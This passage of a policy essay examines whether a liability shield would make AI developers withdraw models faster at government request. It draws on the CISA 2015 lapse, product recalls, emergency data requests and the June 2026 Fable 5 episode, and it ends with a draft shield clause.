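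Sharing seems to have held up much better than that. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady right now", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The effect of the lapse appeared limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension.

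Andersen credited the steady flow partly to his agency's reputation, so he had some reason to sound positive. Daniel's comment is more persuasive because he wants Congress to renew the Act and could have helped his case by describing a collapse in sharing. But he knows most about companies that had already joined a sharing group, which were probably the least likely to stop. He suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged other organisations from starting to share or from sharing more, an effect that would not show up in a count of existing participants.

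Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that federal officials, executives and experts worried that businesses afraid of legal risk might be giving the government less information, but they gave no measurements. The article also suggested that any companies that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of barely two months. This is plausible, since their lawyers would soon have to review the decision again.

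The Congressional Research Service continued to warn that the market might collapse even after the Act's first lapse. The warning appears in the November 2025 version of its report, published two days after that lapse ended, and again in the May 2026 version. Companies had gone six weeks without the Act during the first lapse and were still buying and selling security services.

After the lapse, Morrison Foerster told clients in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025) that sharing was still permissible but riskier, especially between private companies. The firm advised them to record their reasons for sharing and revisit their agreements with other companies. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) similarly found that sharing had continued while companies reassessed their risks. A company with 90 minutes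 to withdraw a model would have no time for this kind of review.

Other events make the first lapse hard to interpret. It began on the same day as the longest government shutdown in US history, so a fall in reports to federal agencies might have been due to absent staff rather than legal fears. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that Homeland Security promised to keep its sharing platform running. That made it easy for companies to carry on as before, which could have kept reports up despite legal fears. The department could have tested the forecasts by publishing weekly counts of companies' reports from before, during and after the lapse.

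We can learn almost nothing from the second lapse. It started on a Saturday and ended the following Tuesday, and few companies would rewrite their procedures in that time.

### Whether the renewals reached back

Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively. During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have done so. A general counsel who thought such a bill likely to pass would have seen little risk in sharing without protection for a few weeks, especially since lawsuits are usually filed later than that. The Act also continued to protect anything companies had shared before it expired.

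Two law firms describe the February 2026 renewal differently. Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says that Congress renewed the Act retroactively from its original expiry. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) says that Congress changed only the end date.

Both firms could be right. Under its original text, the Act is in effect for a period that begins on 18 December 2015 and ends on 30 September 2025. If Congress changes only the end date, the text describes one unbroken period that includes the lapse. A company sued over information it shared in October 2025 would rely on that reading.

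The plaintiff could reasonably reply that the Supreme Court said in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should presume a new law doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. She could add that Peters thought it necessary to write a separate retroactive clause. She might also cite the federal cybersecurity agency's guidance, which lists both lapses as gaps in protection, according to Bureaucracy Times.

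The lapse therefore tested how companies behave when they briefly doubt that they are protected, and many had good reason to think the doubt would pass. It is weaker evidence about companies that have never had a shield. It is also weaker evidence about model withdrawals, because sending an indicator to another company costs very little, whereas a developer that withdraws its main model loses revenue every hour.

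Supporters of the Act say its ten-year record is clearer. CNAS says it has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defences, and Wiley's note credits it with a better response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. As evidence, the note quotes an FBI official who praised the telephone companies for letting the bureau's technicians in to help. His quoted remark doesn't mention the Act, and companies can invite investigators into their networks without it. The Act may well have made the companies' lawyers more comfortable, but the quotation doesn't show how much.

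### The fight over renewal

The Act now expires on 11 December 2026. The Senate approved that date by 90 votes to 6 in August, as part of a temporary funding bill (MeriTalk, *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*, 2026). The House's own bill would have ended a week earlier, but the House accepted the Senate's version in September.

A ten-year renewal has support from both parties, and the House included one in the annual defence bill it passed in July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) explains that section 1706 of the bill would keep the Act in force through 2035, define AI in the statute, and address AI tools used strictly for cybersecurity. As MeriTalk describes it, the section would improve the sharing of threat information but would not protect a company that switches off a product.

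On 1 November, 35 business associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked congressional negotiators to keep the section. They argued that defenders need to share information quickly to keep up with AI-assisted attackers, and that this speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The first lapse doesn't support such a strong claim, at least for a period of a few weeks.

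Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups as saying that, according to the administration, the Treasury Department's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. The clearinghouse helps companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. New projects may need the shield more than established ones, because their participants have no habit of sharing and no existing contracts with each other.

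The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. He has refused to allow a long-term renewal unless it includes his amendment against government pressure on social media companies. Paul told Roll Call that the amendment would stop officials from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" to restrict speech. He is angry about the cybersecurity agency's efforts to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Peters says that Paul has confused the agency with the Act because both are abbreviated as CISA.

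Paul's amendment has little to do with sharing threat indicators, but it would be much more relevant to a shield for AI withdrawals, because such a shield could make it easier for officials to censor a model. Paul or his allies would probably ask for a similar clause.

Paul may soon lose his power to block a renewal. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were set to take control of both chambers, so a Democrat would chair the committee from January. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, has co-sponsored his bill to renew the Act for ten years without changes. Roll Call notes, however, that she is not certain to become chair.

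The Senate has been slow to take up the defence bill. An attempt to open debate failed by 50 votes to 46 in July, when Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. In early December, negotiators were working on another temporary funding bill that would run until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Lawmakers have extended the Act through such bills before. If this one doesn't extend the Act and the defence bill isn't law by 11 December, the Act will lapse for a third time.

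## Judging whether fear of lawsuits would delay a withdrawal

A liability shield speeds up a withdrawal only if fear of lawsuits was slowing the developer down. Most companies seem to have kept sharing threat information while the 2015 Act was lapsed, and the telephone companies largely kept helping with surveillance while customers were suing them. But neither group lost much revenue by cooperating, whereas a developer would lose a lot by withdrawing its main model. Product recalls are a closer comparison on revenue, because a company that agrees to one loses sales. It also has no general immunity. Emergency requests for user data show how companies behave when they must answer within hours and a statute protects them.

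### Telling motives apart

The ideal test would be to make the same request to many similar developers, shield only some of them from liability, and compare how many complied and how fast. Governments have made too few withdrawal requests for that. Comparing industries is a rough substitute, because recalls and data requests differ from withdrawals in many ways besides the shield.

A developer may also refuse for reasons that a shield wouldn't change, and its behaviour gives some clues about which reason matters most. If it mainly fears lawsuits, it will probably ask for a written order and comply as soon as it gets one, because the order gives it a defence. If it worries about lost sales, it will probably resist orders as well as requests, and give up a minor product more readily than its best seller. It is likely to ask for evidence if it doubts the danger, to question the official's authority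 or motives if it distrusts him, and to bargain over the public announcement if it fears embarrassment.

These clues can mislead. A developer that asks for an order may want legal cover, or it may be betting that officials won't issue one. Its own explanation is little better as evidence, because a company that wants a shield has reason to exaggerate its fear of lawsuits. The most convincing evidence would be a private offer to switch the model off immediately in return for a signed order.

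### Product recalls

American companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, after talks with a regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles household goods such as toys and heaters, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food, medicines and medical devices.

CPSC (2026) reported a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in the year to January 2026, and said companies had recalled about 26 million items. It said the total was 32% higher than the year before. But CPSC (2025) gave the 2024 figure as 369, which would make the increase 47%, so the two comparisons probably use different periods. The total overstates how often companies cooperate, because it includes warnings the commission issued on its own, typically when a company wouldn't agree to a recall.

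Regulators seldom use their powers to compel a recall. In 2011, Congress gave the FDA the power to order food recalls, but the agency didn't issue its first order until April 2018, after a company refused to recall kratom products contaminated with salmonella. In two cases in 2013, the FDA began the formal process, but the companies recalled their products before it issued an order. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relies heavily on persuasion because it generally has to hold a formal hearing before it can order a recall, which can take years.

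Hundreds of companies a year therefore pull products from sale without immunity from customers' lawsuits. This is good evidence that a shield isn't always necessary, but recall law pushes companies to cooperate in ways that AI law doesn't. A company that learns of a serious hazard must report it to the CPSC, normally within 24 hours, and hiding it can be a crime. The commission said that in its record year it obtained a guilty plea over portable air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and one death. It also reported obtaining $38.4 million in civil penalties and restitution from various companies that year.

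Companies that agree to recall a product also get some legal protection. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product once it has been voluntarily recalled in consultation with the commission. A manufacturer that has promised a shop 10,000 heaters and then recalls them can therefore say that delivering them would be illegal. No such ban applies when an AI developer agrees to withdraw a model, so its customers can say that it was free to keep serving them.

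The rules of evidence also reduce the legal risk of a withdrawal. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that a product was defective, and many courts apply this rule to recalls. Some courts don't apply the rule if the government forced the company to act, which gives companies a reason to recall a product before they have to.

Recalls can still be slow. In 2017 the health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that companies started them an average of 57 days (median 29) after the FDA learned of the possible hazard. The sample was not random, and the 57 days include time the FDA spent testing food and deciding what to ask for. The inspector general criticised the FDA for lacking procedures to ensure that companies acted promptly, and did not blame fear of customers' lawsuits.

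Peloton, an exercise equipment company, at first refused to recall its Tread+ treadmill. In April 2021, after reports of 39 accidents, including a child's death, the CPSC warned families with small children to stop using it. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It recalled the treadmill 18 days later, and its chief executive apologised for the company's first response to the CPSC's request. Peloton expected to lose about $165 million in revenue, and it later paid a $19 million penalty, mostly for reporting the accidents late. In public, it had disputed how dangerous the treadmill was. Fear of lawsuits should have made it act sooner, since each new injury could bring another claim.

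### Emergency requests for user data

When police believe someone's life is in danger, they can ask a technology company for a user's data without a warrant, such as where a missing child's phone last connected. The Stored Communications Act normally forbids the company to hand over this data. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Section 2707 gives a complete defence to a company that relied in good faith on a statutory authorisation.

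The defence succeeded in *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless* (2017). A man sued Verizon for giving his phone records to a detective, who had certified on a form that the request might involve a danger of death or serious injury. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit.

Companies remain free to refuse. Meta states in *Government Requests for User Data* that it "may voluntarily disclose" information in an emergency, and OpenAI (2026) applies a similar good-faith test. Anthropic normally requires a subpoena or warrant but makes an exception if immediate disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death.

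Several companies publish how often they comply with government requests. The figures below for Apple and those from Snap's *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices* cover American requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's figures cover the same months but aren't separated by country. The older Google data come from *Exhibit E* (2017), a court exhibit hosted by EFF, a digital-rights group.

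| Company | Emergency requests | Company gave data | Comparison with legal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1,143 | 75% | 91% of account requests |
| Snap | 3,081 | 68% | 86% of search warrants |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10% | 83% of requests for content |
| Google, first half of 2017 | 475 | 80% | 85% of search warrants |

All four companies complied less often with emergency requests than with legal demands, even though the law protects them in both cases. However, the percentages understate Apple's willingness to help. It rejected or challenged 115 of the American emergency requests, and in another 172 cases it provided nothing for other reasons, such as having no relevant data. Excluding those 172, Apple provided data in 88% of cases. Apple rejects requests that are unclear or don't show a real emergency, so the shield leaves it room to use its judgment.

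OpenAI's single disclosure shows that an AI developer with a good defence may still refuse most emergency requests, though it is too little to generalise from. The number of requests is growing, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 in the first half of 2026.

Apple's figures for other countries make it harder to attribute the high compliance rate to the American defence. The company gave data in response to 86% of British emergency requests and 87% of Japanese ones, compared with 75% of American ones. British and Japanese law may protect Apple just as well, and police there may write better requests. Still, if American law were the main reason Apple cooperates, the American rate would probably not be among the lower ones.

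Some companies are reluctant to disclose data voluntarily even when the law allows it. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* says the company discloses customer data only when legally compelled, and would refuse a voluntary request made under Executive Order 12333, a presidential directive on foreign intelligence. Microsoft sells cloud services to foreign governments and companies, and a reputation for helping American intelligence agencies could cost it more than any lawsuit.

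We can't tell from these figures what would happen without the defence. Companies would almost certainly hand over less data without it, because disclosing the data would usually be illegal and each affected customer could claim at least $1,000. No comparable statute forbids a developer from switching off its own model, so removing legal risk would probably make less difference to withdrawals.

Apple also reports on requests that look more like withdrawals, in which officials ask it to restrict or delete a customer's account. It requires a court order showing that the customer used the account unlawfully, unless it has verified that the case involves a child in danger. American agencies made 78 such requests in the second half of 2025, and Apple granted all but four. So Apple will release data on a good-faith request, where a statute protects it, but usually requires a court order before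 it cuts off service. This difference is some of the best evidence that legal protection matters. But Apple may instead think that closing an account is rarely urgent, and that a customer who could lose years of photographs deserves a judge's decision first.

### Forged emergencies

Impostors have exploited emergency data requests. A hacker breaks into a police officer's email account, or buys access to one, and asks a technology company for someone's data, claiming that a person will soon die or be badly hurt. The procedure is meant to work without a judge's signature, so the company can't ask for one, and employees who stop to check may worry that someone will die because of the delay.

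Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent fake emergency requests in 2021. Such mistakes may reflect too little scrutiny of requests, according to AtlasVPN, a privacy company cited by vpnMentor. CyberInsider says that Reddit caught nine fake emergency requests in one reporting period. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts.

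Someone could forge a withdrawal request to make a lot of money betting against the stocks of the developer's customers, or to disable a model that defenders were using during an attack. The developer would be easier to fool if it had never dealt with the official before and had only 90 minutes to comply. Calling the department back on a known number would take a few minutes and catch most impostors, so the risk of forgery justifies a short delay but not one of several hours.

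### Six hours' delay in a hypothetical case

Suppose an official asks the hypothetical developer from the earlier estimate to withdraw its model. The fees at stake over 19 days are $489 million. If the developer agrees, it thinks it has a 10% chance of losing that amount to customers in court. If it waits six hours for a formal order, that chance falls to 1%.

Expected cost of agreeing at once: 10% × $489 million = $48.9 million

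Expected cost of waiting: 1% × $489 million = $4.9 million

Waiting therefore saves the developer about $44 million in expected claims. But the developer also estimates a 5% chance that the model will help someone cause a disaster, with $2 billion in liability to the victims. It assumes that a tenth of that liability would arise during the six hours.

Expected cost of the delay: 5% × $2 billion × 10% = $10 million

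The developer does about $34 million better by waiting. Agreeing at once is better for it only if the chance of a disaster is above 22%, since 22% × $2 billion × 10% is also $44 million.

A shield changes the first calculation. If it reduced the chance of losing in court after a request from 10% to 1%, the developer would gain no legal advantage by waiting, and the delay would still cost it $10 million. At a 5% chance of disaster, a shield that reduced the chance of losing to only about 3% would be enough.

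The result depends heavily on the amount at stake. The $489 million figure is very cautious because it includes all the fees as a possible loss, though many customers would have paid nothing while the model was off. The same developer faced possible claims of about $115 million after a request, or $35 million under stricter terms.

| Amount at stake | What waiting saves in expected claims | Chance of disaster at which the developer should agree at once |
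|---|---|---|
| $489 million | $44 million | 22% |
| $115 million | $10.4 million | 5.2% |
| $35 million | $3.2 million | 1.6% |

If the chance of disaster is 5% and the developer has $115 million at stake, the choice between withdrawing the model and refusing is almost even. With $35 million at stake, the developer should agree immediately to withdraw it, even without a shield. Contract terms that limit the developer's liability can therefore achieve much of what a shield would.

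Lost sales also give the developer a reason to wait, with or without a shield. The model earns about $6.4 million in six hours, which the developer keeps if it waits. Officials may even back down, and if there is a 10% chance that no order ever comes, refusing is worth another $48.9 million in expected sales, more than the $44 million it saves in claims. A fully protected developer would then still have a strong financial reason to wait, even allowing for the extra risk of leaving the model online. The $48.9 million estimate is somewhat high, because some customers would have moved to the developer's older models and kept paying.

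Officials can also reduce the delay by issuing orders faster. If the order arrived after one hour and the risk was spread evenly over time, the expected cost of the delay would fall from $10 million to about $1.7 million. This works only if a law clearly allows officials to issue the order.

The best argument for a shield in this example is that victims of a cyberattack often can't recover their losses from the company whose model helped the attacker, so the developer leaves those losses out of its calculation. If victims could recover only a fifth, the $2 billion in liability would represent $10 billion in harm, and a six-hour delay would cause $50 million in expected harm. The developer would save $44 million by waiting, which is less than the harm it would cause. A shield would remove its reason to wait, but the customers would have to absorb losses they might otherwise have recovered.

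### Whether lawsuits were the obstacle in June 2026

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic was asked to withdraw Fable 5. It did so that night, after an order arrived. Published accounts contain some evidence for each possible motive.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Anthropic refused a request but obeyed an order | No published account of the calls mentions customers' contracts |
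| Lost sales | Fable 5 was its newest product, and it was preparing to list its shares | It cut off Americans too, although the order didn't require it |
| Doubt about the danger | It called the jailbreak minor and later published tests | None |
| Distrust of officials | It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon | It was still talking to the White House |
| Loss of face | A recall would have embarrassed a company known for safety | It announced the suspension the same night |

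Doubt about the danger has the most support as a reason for delay. A source at Anthropic told Daily Sabah that the company had completed testing with the government before the launch and received approval to release Fable 5. The source said Anthropic had immediately asked exactly what the threat was so that it could fix the problem. According to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders later supported the company's view in an open letter that said Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous.

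Officials gave a different account. One said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Officials in several departments thought the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously. Even on their account, the problem was Anthropic's attitude to the danger rather than fear of lawsuits.

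If Anthropic thought the danger was tiny, a shield would probably not have changed its decision. In the hypothetical example, if the chance of disaster is 0.1%, a six-hour delay has an expected cost of $200,000, far less than the $6.4 million in sales that the developer keeps. Better evidence could have changed that calculation. Apple has a good-faith defence but still rejects emergency data requests that don't show a real emergency, and a demand without details might fail the same test. Peloton's case also resembles Anthropic's, since both companies publicly disputed the danger and had a lot of revenue to lose.

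The case that liability was the obstacle rests more on which requests developers granted. Anthropic quickly cut off one foreign telecoms company from Mythos, which created one potential plaintiff. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, which wasn't yet on general release, to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*. The request that Anthropic refused would have affected every Fable 5 customer. Developers may also have promised large customers more than their standard terms do, and their lawyers would have kept any concern about those contracts private.

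This pattern fits fear of lawsuits, but it fits fear of lost sales equally well, because the requests that created few potential plaintiffs also cost little revenue. Three cases are too few to tell the two motives apart.

Anthropic's complaint about paperwork is also ambiguous. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It might have wanted such a document to judge the danger or to show a court later. If it mainly wanted legal cover, though, it could have offered to suspend the model as soon as officials put the demand in writing, and neither side has described such an offer. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 online for more than four and a half hours after the order came. Technical work or reading an unfamiliar directive may have taken some of that time, but a company that was only waiting for an order could have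 prepared the shutdown that afternoon.

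## Drafting a shield for AI withdrawals

If Congress decides to shield developers, despite the thin evidence that lawsuits delay them, it could add a clause to a bill that lets officials shut models down. The House's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a useful drafting exercise because it leaves customers free to sue a developer that obeys an order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-ranking post, so he will have some influence over any amended version next year.

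### What the shutdown bills leave out

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Officials who expected an imminent attack could therefore only make a request. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill's definitions don't easily cover a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. Officials might call it a loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Anthropic could reply that a jailbroken model is usually pursuing its user's goal.

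The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs if a model presents an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
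|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When catastrophic risk is imminent |
| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable |
| When it must end | No rule | When the risk has passed or the order's own criteria are met |
| How users find out | The developer notifies them where practicable | Commerce publishes final orders |
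| Maximum civil fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |
| Shield from customers' claims | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act contains a liability shield, but only for the licensed auditors who would check the largest developers. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Because the immunity covers only losses from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a customer who loses service because of an auditor's false alarm could apparently still sue. A shield for withdrawals should probably cover the auditor as well as the developer, or auditors will have a reason to keep quiet when they are unsure.

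The bill also preserves generally applicable state law, including the contract law that most customers would rely on. Its text may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes it describes concern state AI laws, incident reporting and audits, and none would protect a developer from its customers' claims.

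### Who may make the request, and in what form

The simplest shield would cover only withdrawals that the government orders. Contract law already excuses most breaches caused by a government order, so the shield would mainly get lawsuits dismissed faster. It would also make officials take formal responsibility for every withdrawal. But it would not protect a developer that agrees to a request in the first hour, and under the AI Kill Switch Act the government could not issue an order until after an incident.

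Congress could close that gap by improving the order instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment, and skip advance notice if the danger is too close. The order would take effect on delivery. If officials can send a binding order as quickly as an email, they have little reason to make requests, and developers have little need for a shield that covers complying with requests. That would be a better reform than such a shield, which is a stopgap for a law that lacks this power.

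The two approaches also conflict. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's order procedure as "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal action for that purpose would be unenforceable, and a phone call asking for a withdrawal is arguably such an action. If a developer agreed to the request, a customer could argue that Congress had told developers they could safely refuse, which would undercut the coercion argument that McDonnell Douglas won in 1976. If the bill were amended to shield developers that comply with requests, it would also need an exception to the exclusivity clause.

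If the shield covers requests, the list of officials who can make them should be short. The Secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce and their deputies would be enough. A developer can learn four people's names and telephone numbers in advance, and an impostor has fewer identities to steal. A longer list would make it easier to reach someone at night, but a department can keep a deputy on call.

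The request should be in writing, which can include email. It should name the model, the danger, the measure officials want and their legal authority, and state whether the developer may refuse. An official could write this in ten minutes. Oral requests could qualify if the same official confirms them in writing within 24 hours. A developer that acts on a call and never receives the email would have no protection, but it could restore the model the next day. In the earlier example, possible claims reached $115 million over 19 days, or roughly $6 million a day.

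### Which acts and which claims

A shield limited to full shutdowns would give developers a legal reason to shut a model down completely even when a lesser measure would be enough. The clause should therefore also cover slowing the service, disabling a capability and reverting to an older model, all of which the AI Kill Switch Act lists. It should exclude anything the developer does for its own reasons, such as raising prices or permanently retiring the model. Agreements with competitors belong in a separate provision, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a tested procedure for them.

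The clause should bar damages for loss of access under any legal theory, because customers can describe one loss in several ways. A software company whose product failed when the model was withdrawn could sue for breach of contract, unfair business practices or negligence. If the shield barred only contract claims, the software company would sue on one of the other grounds. Shareholders' suits over misleading statements would continue, because they concern what the AI company told investors.

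The shield should also exclude claims for death or physical injury. The patient with chest pain in the earlier example never agreed to the developer's terms and could not have arranged a backup. Allowing his claim creates some risk for the developer, but it would encourage the developer to tell officials which hospitals depend on the model and ask them to exempt those hospitals.

The need for a shield depends partly on other bills. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. In the earlier example, liability limits blocked claims for most of $1.5 billion in customers' lost profits. The draft is about harm that AI systems cause, so a court might not apply it to harm from losing access to one. If it did, the case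 for a shield would be much stronger.

### Why harm from the model stays outside

An official request justifies protecting a developer from claims over withdrawing a model, but not from claims that it built the model badly. If an attacker used the model against a hospital on Monday and the developer withdrew it on Tuesday, the request had nothing to do with the hospital's loss. A shield against the hospital's suit would also weaken the developer's incentive to agree to a withdrawal, since the risk of such suits is a reason to agree.

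A judge can usually separate the two kinds of claim by asking whether the plaintiff would still have a claim if the model had stayed online. The attacked hospital would still have one, but a law firm that missed a filing deadline because its drafting software stopped working would not. Loose wording in the shield could make this distinction less clear. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for auditors covers claims "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophe. If a withdrawal shield used similar wording, a developer could argue that Monday's attack was related to Tuesday's withdrawal.

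Congress gave online platforms broad immunity from suits over users' posts in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) argue that section 230 helped create the modern internet but also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children, and they want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products. Platforms' defenders would dispute how much harm the immunity caused. But courts are still working out its limits after thirty years, so a drafter should be careful with any words that might extend a withdrawal shield beyond claims over lost access.

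A wider shield would also be hard to pass. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, so that they have more incentive to prevent harm.

### Immunity, defence and good faith

Immunity fits withdrawals better than an affirmative defence because the main facts are few and documented: who made the request, when, and what the developer switched off. An affirmative defence would give customers more chance to question the developer, but the developer might spend years proving facts that a judge could read in an email. The FRONTIER Act would stop plaintiffs from demanding an auditor's documents until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. A withdrawal shield could copy this rule, and should bind arbitrators as well as judges because many developers'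 contracts send disputes to arbitration.

Under Section 802, the telephone companies' protection from liability depended on the attorney general's certification after they had complied. A developer would be safer if the original request were enough to prove that the shield applied, because a new administration could not then withhold protection by refusing to certify.

The standard of good faith is harder to choose. If the developer must have reasonably believed that the request was lawful, customers who sue will ask what its lawyers knew, and it will no longer get a quick dismissal. If it loses protection only for wilful misconduct, as auditors do under the FRONTIER Act, it could ignore plain signs of abuse. A better rule would treat legality and authenticity differently. A company with 90 minutes can't research an official's powers, so it should lose protection for complying with an unlawful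 request only if it actually knew the request was unlawful. It can call the department to check whether the request is genuine, so the clause should require reasonable steps to verify that.

The clause also needs an exception for collusion. A developer that is losing money on a contract might ask a friendly official to request the model's withdrawal, then tell the customer that the government made it stop.

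### Time limits, notice and state law

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders. A developer may petition the Secretary, but the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The developer then has to persuade a court or wait. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days are better, because officials must make a new finding to renew a final order.

A request should last much less time than an order, since no one has had to justify it formally. Seven days would give engineers time to repair a simple flaw and officials time to prepare an order, which they can issue if the danger is real. If they lack the power to issue one, Congress should decide whether to grant it, and customers shouldn't bear months of losses in the meantime.

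A strict duty to restore service when the government's request ends could force a developer to put back a model it now thinks is dangerous. It would be safer to end the liability protection at that point and let the developer keep the model offline at its own legal risk under its contracts. The developer would need a short grace period to restart the service. Two days seems enough, since Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

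Customers need to know quickly that officials were involved so that they can plan or object. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to notify users after an order, to the extent practicable, of the order and its effect on them. The shield should require the same notice after a request. Officials could withhold details of the danger but not their department's name. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on notice because Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which can last 45 days.

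Most customers would sue under state law, so the clause must override it expressly. Courts are reluctant to infer that Congress meant to displace state law, and neither House bill mentions customers' claims. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. A customer might call a state's contract remedies "more protective", so a shield added to Trahan's version would need to rule out that argument. The shield could still let states require larger refunds.

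A federal shield can cover requests from federal officials and leave each state to write rules for requests from its own officials. A state shield would face an extra obstacle because the Constitution bars states from impairing existing contracts without adequate justification.

An expiry date would make Congress review how officials had used the shield. Four years would probably be long enough to collect a few cases. The clause should keep protecting conduct that took place before the expiry date. Congress should not tie renewal to government funding bills, because doing so has caused the 2015 Act to lapse twice.

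### A sample clause

A clause for the AI Kill Switch Act might read:

1. A developer is not liable for damages over users' loss of access to a model if it restricted the model because of a qualifying request or a shutdown order under this Act. Once the developer produces the request or order, a court or arbitrator shall allow no discovery until it has ruled on dismissal.
2. A qualifying request comes from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Homeland Security or Commerce. It states in writing the model, the danger, the measure sought, the legal authority, and whether the developer may refuse. An oral request qualifies if the same official confirms it in writing within 24 hours.
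3. Protection continues until two days after the request or order ends. A request ends after seven days, and officials may not renew it.
4. Protection extends to other users whom the developer cut off in order to comply. After three days, it extends to them only while the developer cannot reasonably serve them separately.
5. To claim protection, the developer must tell affected users within 24 hours which department acted, and refund all of them for lost service within 30 days. A minor failure that it corrects within another 30 days does not forfeit protection.
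6. Protection survives a later ruling that the request or order was unlawful, unless the developer knew this when it complied. It covers a forged request or order if the developer took reasonable steps to check it.
7. This section does not bar claims for harm from the model's operation, or for death or physical injury. It does not protect a developer that sought the request to escape a contract, or that acted on a request aimed at named customers or lawful opinions.
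8. This section overrides contrary state law, except laws that require larger refunds. It expires after four years but continues to protect earlier conduct.

The fifth paragraph requires refunds for everyone because a developer could otherwise refund only the large customers likely to sue. The allowance for minor failures follows the AI Kill Switch Act, which excuses small violations that a company corrects within 30 days. Without this allowance, a developer that missed one email could lose its protection against lawsuits from thousands of customers.

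### The clause in four cases

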